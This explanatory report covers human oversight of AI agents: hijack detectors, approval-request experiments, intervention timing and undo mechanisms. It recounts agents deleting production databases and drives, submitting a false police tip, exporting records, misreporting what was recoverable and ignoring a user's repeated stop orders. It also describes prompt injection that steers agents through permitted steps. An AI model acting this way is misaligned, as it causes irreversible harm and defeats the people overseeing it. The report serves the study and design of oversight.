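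The detector in the second row ranks a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one 88 percent of the time, which is respectable by the usual measure. But because hijacking is rare, it still raises about 12 false alerts for every true one, just as most of a machine reviewer's blocks can be false alarms when harm is rare. If an analyst needed four minutes per alert, roughly what people took to judge an answer with Magentic-UI, 203 alerts would take more than 13 hours to read. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, about one alert in 250 would be real.

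This detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39 percent of the harmless sessions included because they are hard to tell from attacks. A company whose legitimate work looks unusual would therefore get many more false alerts than the table suggests.

To test the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from detectors that had learned to rely on them. With every name visible, the detector that follows the order of calls ranked sessions best of the first three, and the one that looks only at general behaviour ranked them worst. The call-order detector lost its advantage once about half the calls involved unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, it ranked sessions worst and the general-behaviour detector ranked them best. The call-order detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 74 percent.

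Most of this damage occurs because the detectors were never trained on unknown tools. When the researchers hid some tool names during training as well, the same detector's false alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent, although it still ranked sessions less well than before. Companies often add tools to their agents, so a detector trained without hidden names could start performing worse soon after it goes into use.

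The full-text detector's excellent results didn't carry over to AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kolluri and colleagues used. On that benchmark, it and every other detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as chance. The full-text detector had learned quirks of the synthetic data. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the harmless training sessions and under 5 percent of the attacked ones.

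Meta's AlignmentCheck did transfer. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the text the agent read, and has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Claude Code's reviewer does something similar before an action runs. AlignmentCheck ranked AgentDojo sessions correctly 93 percent of the time, though Meta had evaluated its prompt on the same tasks. At a 2 percent attack rate, most of its alerts would still be false. With an open Llama model, about one in ten alerts would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about one in three would be real on AgentDojo, but only one in 19 on AgentDrift.

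These percentages come from simulated sessions, and nobody knows what share of real sessions is hijacked. Even so, a company should test a detector on its own traffic before trusting the alerts.

Anthropic has carried out a much larger audit of its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of relevant transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across this set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

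Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An audit this large is feasible, at least for a company with Anthropic's resources and a specific sign to look for. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months because the earlier search hadn't covered the right files.

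### Ten weeks to find a false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages during a test at Anthropic. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal, the page contained no description of a suspect.

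Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the false tip about the murder on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police had held the tip since July but didn't know about it until Anthropic called. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. So a filter at the receiving end had prevented the harm months before anyone reviewed the session. If the tip had reached detectives, Anthropic could have withdrawn it in October, but they would already have spent time on it.

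The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic described the effects of this and the other incidents in its report as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but the effects were minimal partly because of the spam filter.

The company responded mainly by moving its checks earlier. It ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

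### What undoing requires

Late discovery would matter less if people could reverse everything an agent does. Wang and colleagues classed 42 of their 695 incidents as having no effective repair. In 22 of these, chatbots and similar systems kept repeating a false statement after someone had complained. In the other 20, the system had been working largely on its own, and repair would have required reversing an action. Wang and colleagues argue that designers can't add an undo button later, because whether an action can be undone depends on what it left intact.

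A user of Antigravity, Google's programming agent, wanted to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Staged deletion would have helped, because it moves deleted files to a holding area and erases them only after a set period, such as 30 days. It protects the user only if the agent has no command that skips the holding area.

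Backups need similar protection. An agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup stored on the same volumes. It was using an access key issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete production data. A backup is useful after such an accident only if the agent's keys don't work on it, which usually means keeping it in a separate account.

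Nor should a user rely on the agent to say what is recoverable, since Replit's agent was wrong about the database it had deleted.

Messages and disclosures can't be taken back once someone has read them. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. With delayed sending, the mail program holds the agent's message in an outbox, and the user can cancel it until the delay runs out.

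The delay has to suit the person's habits, since ten minutes won't help someone who reviews the agent's work in the evening. For the hotel booking, the agent could hold the passport scan until then without causing a problem, because the hotel doesn't need it before the guest arrives. A reply to an urgent question couldn't wait that long. With payments, the person can sometimes recover the money afterwards through a refund or dispute.

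Errors can also spread before anyone reviews them. Lovable, a service that builds applications with an AI agent, produced a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the code before release would have taken a moment. Afterwards, someone had to repair each application, and no repair could make the exposed records private again.

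Some actions affect people who have no connection with the agent. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system to see what it could do and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The agent's user could read the trace to see what had happened, but the removed member couldn't, and may never have known why they lost their place. A backup of the user's own files wouldn't have helped either of them. The gym could have prevented the removal by letting each member's account change only that member's bookings.

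## Whether people notice a bad action when asked to approve it

Once a stranger has opened a passport scan, the disclosure can't be undone. For actions like this, an approval request may be the last useful check, and it works only if the person answering notices that something is wrong. People who want a user present when the agent acts expect that the user usually will notice, while supporters of machine reviewers expect that the user usually won't. The best evidence for the second view is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

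### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

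The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's machine reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
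|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding human approval would therefore have stopped six more commands than the automated reviewer did alone, but it would have meant asking a person about every command.

Commands that the machine reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers and the reviewer had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

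Testers' refusals also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains at least part of this decline. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who clicked through requests fastest may also have reached the fiftieth soonest. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why about five in six testers who met the command early approved it.

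### How far the result reaches

The testers had nothing to lose, and could have correctly reasoned that wiping a disk does no harm on a machine that someone else set up for a study. Research on browser security warnings gives some idea of how much this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which 53 percent of 57 people clicked through a warning on a bank's website. Among those using their own passwords, only 36 percent did. In another study it reviews, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

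Programmers working on their own code would therefore probably refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did. But even a refusal rate three times as high would be only 41 percent, which would not change the conclusion.

The choice of commands may matter more. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, so the experiment measured whether people recognise danger, which the machine reviewer does well. The reviewer's known weakness is judging whether the user gave permission. Users have an advantage here because they know what they asked for, and can notice when a request names a different job from the one they wanted to cancel. The testers had little chance to use that knowledge.

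Anthropic also did not compare false alarms on the same set of requests. The reviewer's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent comes from an earlier test, and there is no matching figure for the testers. The nearest substitute is the 3 percent of requests that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. If the testers refused harmless requests about that often, their 13.6 percent refusal rate for dangerous requests means that some of them recognised the danger. Their 5 percent rate late in a session would be barely above the ordinary 3 percent.

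Anthropic was also testing its own product, and nobody has repeated the experiment independently. We also can't learn from it how a rested expert would handle two or three important requests a day. A chart that Willison reproduces describes the testers as developers, so most of them could presumably read a command, but they were answering dozens of requests about work they didn't care about. The result is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every step, but only weak evidence against asking one to approve a bank transfer.

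### What people do in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent. Companies and critics often cite such rates as proof that nobody reads the requests.

Approval rates alone can't prove that. If 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99 percent of all proposals. A person who approves 97 percent refuses 30 in 1,000, and those 30 might include all ten harmful actions or none of them. The important measure is how often people refuse harmful actions, which an approval rate doesn't show. The experiment does measure this, but only for one kind of command.

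Better evidence comes from people who have arranged not to be asked, and so cannot notice a bad action when approving it. Nearly half of command-line users had written broad standing permissions, and Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them.

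For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115 more. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, where it could do little damage. This is reasonable if the sandbox is secure.

Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because few people like to admit this.

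Users become less careful because they rarely find anything harmful in the requests they read. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A user would have to read for nearly three hours, on average, to find a harmful one, and would learn from all the harmless ones that "yes" is the right answer. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

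But people stay more careful with some requests than with others. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent at requests they hadn't expected. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the whole C drive of a confined machine. He wanted to know why, and said that if a deletion was justified he would rather do it himself. These are people's own accounts, and Anthropic's testers presumably thought they were careful too. Still, they suggest that people are more likely to examine a request carefully when it looks different from the ones before it.

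### What older research explains

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined chemical plants and flight decks where a computer did the routine work while a person watched for trouble. Companies had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly.

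Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which showed that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but that the operator wouldn't notice the alarm failing after it had worked for a long time.

Bainbridge's conclusion applies directly to a user watching an agent compare flights. It applies less well to approval requests, because the agent stops and shows the user a question, so the user doesn't have to spot the right moment to step in. Over time, though, users lose the habit of reading the question. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who couldn't check a fast calculation as it happened, users also know something the computer doesn't, such as which dates they want at a hotel.

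Machine reviewers have the same problem as a failed alarm, because the user gets no signal when the reviewer wrongly allows an action. Someone who has worked for months without seeing a harmful action has little reason to look for one.

Industrial plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science news site Kopalnia Wiedzy, describes a similar proposal by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that users should state their reasons before they approve an agent's work, except on minor matters. The extra effort might make users think, but if they have to give reasons forty times a day, they may soon paste the same sentence each time, with as little attention as the operators gave their logs.

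The other remedy is to make failures more common so that people stay alert. A company could plant fake dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's experiment did once per session. Bainbridge thought artificially raising the computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Practice sessions separate from real work would avoid this problem.

#### Trust on the first request

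Automation bias can affect a person's first decision, whereas fatigue takes repetition. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that were working against their interests. Each person did only three tasks. When a disclaimer at the start was the only warning, 8.6 percent noticed anything unusual. The share rose to 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer and to 25 percent with an alert that halted the work until the person acknowledged it.

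Technical expertise didn't help people notice. With the disclaimer alone, 6.8 percent of people with advanced technical skills noticed something, compared with 9.6 percent of the others. The difference is too small to show that experts do worse, but the result doesn't suggest that more skilled users would solve the problem. People who were confident they could spot problems didn't spot more of them either.

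The alerts worked best where people could check the answer easily. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8 to 50 percent in a web search task and from 6.3 to 40 percent in a letter-writing task, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel options and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. Although the groups were small, the pattern is discouraging for agents that book and send things, because people who are interrupted still need something they can check quickly.

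Li and colleagues also found that people who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing alerts. They took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

#### Browser warnings

Field data contradict the belief, based in large part on laboratory studies, that people ignore every security message. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed users during normal browsing in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9 to 23 percent of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33 percent of the warnings in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

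The gap between the two browsers suggests that the warning's design matters a lot. Firefox required three clicks to continue and remembered the decision by default, whereas Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt didn't isolate which difference caused the gap. They found that a fifth of the Firefox users who continued also unticked a default option, so at least some people ignored the advice deliberately.

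People heeded warnings about malicious sites more often than warnings about a site's identity. This would be expected if people learn from experience, because the malicious-site warnings were almost always right, while the identity warnings often came from a harmless error in a site's setup.

The good results for browser warnings don't carry over to routine approval requests from agents. A browser interrupts only when it has detected a possible problem, and it advises the user to turn back. Most agent requests are for permission to do ordinary work, and they don't indicate which ones need more thought. The results may carry over to an automated reviewer that rarely calls in a person and, when it does, states what it found.

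### Requests that nobody could judge

The people discussed so far missed problems they could have seen, but some approval requests leave out what even a careful user would need to spot the problem. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that Claude's Chrome extension asked before clicking but showed only that the agent wanted to click an element, not which one or why. The report was about agent data injection, in which false details in data the agent trusts lead it to take a wrong action while its approval requests still look routine.

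Approval requests often give people little information about the action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. The least informative prompts amounted to "Allow this action?" with no context. Many others showed the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people can't. The most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change, appeared in less common kinds of request.

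Even a programmer may learn little from the command they are asked to approve. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an uninformative approval request contributed to the damage.

A request can also be complete and accurate and still hide a problem in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable. To refuse, the user would have to know how the agent made the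 file.

These cases need a different remedy than fatigue does. When a request omits the fact someone needs to judge it, asking them less often or telling them to concentrate won't help.

### Five things a request has to show

The hotel booking shows what a person needs in order to judge a payment or a disclosure.

| Detail | In the hotel booking | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Pay for a room", not "click a button" | A purchase when the user asked for a search |
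| Target | The hotel, the room and the dates | A misread request |
| Amount or data | The final total, or every file attached | A pre-ticked breakfast, or a companion's passport |
| Recipient | The full email address | An address that isn't the hotel's |
| Source | The listing or receipt where the agent found the address | A planted instruction |

Most products could show the first four today, because the agent has to supply them before it can act. The source is harder to show, though the labels used in information-flow control could provide some of it.

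It also matters who writes the request. Hossain and colleagues take the tool, the file and the recipient from a separate record of what the agent is about to do, rather than from the agent's own summary. The approval covers only those details, and if any of them changes afterwards, the system checks the action again. It also quotes the limits the user set at the start word for word, so that nobody has to remember them.

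*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, adds a coloured marker for how easily the user could undo the action, a button for editing the details, and a clear statement that the agent will wait if nobody answers. The marker would help users decide how carefully to check the action, but a green marker on the wrong action could do harm by discouraging them from checking.

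### Do fuller requests help?

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first version showed only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original limits and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but explained how they were connected. In the request involving invoices, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and was about to send it to the auditor, and it left the user to decide whether that was allowed.

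*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar test with people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent handled email, a trip and some purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each action based on a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

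The table sets both studies beside Anthropic's. The times are medians for Hossain and colleagues and an average for Yan.

| Study | What the request showed | Harmful or excessive requests | Of these, refused | Harmless requests refused | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
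| Hossain and colleagues | Details, limits and full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, connected | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |
| Yan | Plain description with data, recipient or amount | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 8 seconds |
| Anthropic | A command | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, showing people the full log instead of the plainest screen clearly helped, raising refusals of harmful requests by 22.5 percentage points. A screen that connected the facts added another 8.3 points and saved about five seconds per request, but with 20 people per screen the extra refusals could be chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either the full log or the connected screen.

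Some of the gain came from people refusing more actions overall, both harmful and harmless. If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the connected screen would stop about three more harmful actions than the plainest screen, and about 58 more harmless actions. The connecting sentence also creates a new weakness, because it comes from software that tracks the agent's files. That software recognised 89 percent of the violations in a separate test, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people would notice if the sentence were wrong.

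Yan's participants decided quickly but still refused most of the excessive actions. Refusal rates varied widely by action. Only 4 of 34 people refused to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful, while 27 refused a public post announcing that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the overall refusal rate to 68 percent. Some people therefore approved an action because they had changed their minds, not because they failed to notice that it was excessive.

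Plain language may not explain the gap between Yan's 59.6 percent and Anthropic's 13.6. In Yan's study, and in the one by Hossain and colleagues, more than a third of the requests were bad, and a person who has just refused two will look harder at the next. Anthropic's testers had seen only ordinary requests. Neither of the studies with fuller requests lasted long enough for people to get bored, so we don't know whether a well-designed request would still work after 49 harmless ones.

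### Do fewer requests help?

Nearly everyone who writes about approval fatigue recommends asking for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. Users want this too. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants who didn't want to be interrupted while the agent searched their files still wanted a preview and a confirmation before it sent an email.

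Yan's experiment tested the advice with two other groups. For one group of 44 people, a machine reviewer let 8 of the 18 actions run and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. About 70 percent of this group's questions therefore concerned a real problem, compared with about 40 percent for people who were asked about everything. The group refused 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, slightly less than the 59.6 percent refused by people who saw all 18 requests, so there was no sign that rarer and better-aimed questions made people more attentive.

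Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the number of requests each person had to answer from 18 to about 11 on average, but these people approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent for people who answered every request.

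Part of this last gap may come from who answered, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private messages wasn't asked about them. Yan also added people to this group after the first round of random assignment. But writing the rules may have made participants feel protected, as the alerts did for some of the people Li and colleagues studied.

Yan's results show that a shorter list of requests isn't enough to make people refuse the bad ones. They don't show that cutting hundreds of requests to a handful is useless, because eighteen requests in about eleven minutes is too few to cause much fatigue. The requests in all three groups described the action in the same neutral words, and users couldn't see why the reviewer had referred a request. Browsers, by contrast, display a warning when a site is suspected of fraud. Hossain and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, in which software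 blocks clear violations and refers the cases it can't settle to a person, naming the missing evidence in the request.

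## How much time a person has to intervene

Someone who notices a bad action still has to stop it before it takes effect. An intervention can succeed only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < intervention window

The window for intervening opens at the first visible sign of trouble. The time to notice runs from then until the person realises something may be wrong, and the time to decide runs from that realisation until they choose to step in. The time to stop runs from when they press a button or send a message until the action can no longer go ahead.

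Designers have the most control over the window and the time to stop, because both depend on software. For example, they can delay a deletion for two days or connect the stop button directly to the program that runs the agent's commands. Alerts and clearer requests can shorten the other two times, but designers cannot guarantee that the user is looking.

Nuclear safety analysts also compare the time an operator has with the time the operator needs. In an analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts simulated accidents to find the latest moment at which an operator could start a safety system by hand. The operator had more time than needed. Because people's speed varies, NRC-funded researchers also studied how to estimate the probability that an operator runs out of time. A nuclear standard listed by GlobalSpec uses response times to determine whether a person may perform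 a safety action or whether it must be automated. The same rule makes sense for AI agents. If a person can't intervene in time, a program has to block or hold the action.

### How long people take

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent they could interrupt. The agent took about 12 to 13 seconds per step, so someone who spotted a bad step had roughly that long before the next one. People spent an average of 14 to 24 seconds per task carrying out steps themselves, but this does not measure how quickly they reacted.

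The approval experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of how long a person takes to decide, typically 8 to 39 seconds per request. But those participants were shown the question, and someone who has to find the problem in a moving display will probably need longer.

Many users aren't looking at the display while an agent runs. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it search the wrong folder. But 11 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They couldn't plan around the wait because a run might take five seconds or an hour. One regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

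Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. The 16 people who tried it spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported more mental effort. A panel like this could help users notice these decisions sooner, at least if they stay at the screen.

An agent can also pause when its user is likely to object. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when people would step in, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8 percent more useful. But the models learned from past interventions, so they may not help with mistakes that people usually miss.

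Takeover times from driving and aviation are a poor guide to how long an agent's user needs. Traffic limits how long a driver has to respond, but most agents can wait before making a payment. Wang and colleagues point out that older research on supervising machines studied trained operators of equipment with fixed functions, not ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. An agent's user may have to come back from another room and work out what the agent has been doing, so times measured with pilots or drivers would probably be too short.

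The effect of habit carries over better. One incident in the collection by Wang and colleagues is a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

### Timing in 695 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built their collection from two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged as agentic, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it had caused no harm, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

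They assigned each remaining incident to one or more of 12 failure types and to low or high autonomy. High autonomy, which applied to 242 of the 695 incidents, means that the agent made and carried out decisions itself while the user only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the collection. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure types, where 1 is perfect agreement.

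Three of the types correspond to parts of the condition for a useful intervention.

| Failure type | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed before the error affected later steps or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | The problem was visible, but the window was too short | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and it didn't work | 25 | 17 | 42 |

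An incident can appear in more than one row. Nearly all the cases that left no time to intervene happened at high autonomy, as one would expect when an agent takes many steps between a person's contributions. In the few low-autonomy cases, the output usually reached its audience as soon as the software produced it. For example, Apple's AI sent a notification naming the winner of a darts championship before the final was played.

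These counts cover only reported cases, so they don't measure how often failures occur. The databases rely on public reports, which tend to over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. When a person stops an agent in time, there is usually no incident to report, so the collection can't show how often interventions succeed. Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all.

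Neither database records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint, so we need to look at individual cases to see how long people had to intervene.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent had run into a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold both. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by Crane, the company's founder.

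The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Anyone watching would have had nine seconds to work out that the string referred to live data and stop the agent, about as long as Yan's participants took to answer a question in plain language. Stopping the agent after it had sent the command would not have prevented the deletion, because the hosting company, Railway, carried it out on its own servers.

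The agent had shown an earlier sign of trouble when it searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A person following its work might have stopped it then, although the search could easily have been mistaken for ordinary troubleshooting.

Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions ran at once, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had lost a volume through the same gap on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that the delay applied only to the dashboard.

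Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which was too late for a nine-second window but would have used less than half a percent of a 48-hour one. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. It also recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. By then, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

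### Stop commands that didn't work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat apps, to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space. This removed her instruction to wait, and she had several minutes to intervene.

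Willison reproduces a Meta AI director's account of trying to stop her agent and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer that hosted it. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

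Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

Yue went from asking a question to giving an order in about a minute, so she noticed and decided quickly enough to save at least part of the inbox. The failure was in the stop control. According to OpenClaw's *queue steering*, an ordinary chat message doesn't interrupt a command that is already running. By default, the agent reads the message only after finishing its current batch of commands. One comment in the screenshot read "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a single command that loops through an inbox could run for minutes.

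OpenClaw also treats certain phrases as orders to abort, but only if the message contains nothing else. A test version that OpenClaw (2026) released shortly after Yue's post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of her orders, but not "stop deleting my emails". Users who don't want to remember the list can choose a setting in which any new message aborts the current run.

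OpenClaw tells users to stop a background process by asking the agent to run the command that kills it. This works only while the agent is still following instructions. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. In one of their cases, a German man couldn't use his phone to stop his Alexa speaker from playing loud music at 2 am, and the police had to go into his flat and unplug it.

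### A queue that nobody checked

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, also controlled a wallet in 2025. An intruder reportedly got into its dashboard at 2:00 am UTC on 18 March and queued two fraudulent prompts, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The agent then sent away 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. Wang and colleagues write that nobody saw the queued prompts until the money was gone.

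The team didn't use the time the queue gave it to intervene, and neither account gives the length of that time. If the agent acted within seconds, a person had no better chance to intervene than at PocketOS. If the prompts waited for an hour, anyone who had opened the dashboard could have removed them. A longer wait wouldn't have helped by itself, because someone also had to know that the prompts were there.

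AIXBT's maintainer blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). An intruder who controls the dashboard might also be able to approve requests that appear there, so a request to confirm a large transfer should go to a separate device. Crane wants a similar confirmation for deletions, such as a text message or email that the agent can't answer.

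The AIXBT team paused the dashboard and replaced its keys after the theft. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the AIXBT account called the theft a "hard-learned lesson about automating high-value txns".

### Checks that wait and checks that only notify

When a check blocks an action until the user answers, the user doesn't have to be quick, because the action can't cause harm while they are thinking. The check fails if the agent can act without an answer, as OpenAI's Operator did when it bought eggs, or if the software treats silence as consent.

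A check that only notifies the person doesn't stop the action, so the warning is useful only if the person can still prevent the effect after receiving it. The credit card alert about the eggs came too late for that.
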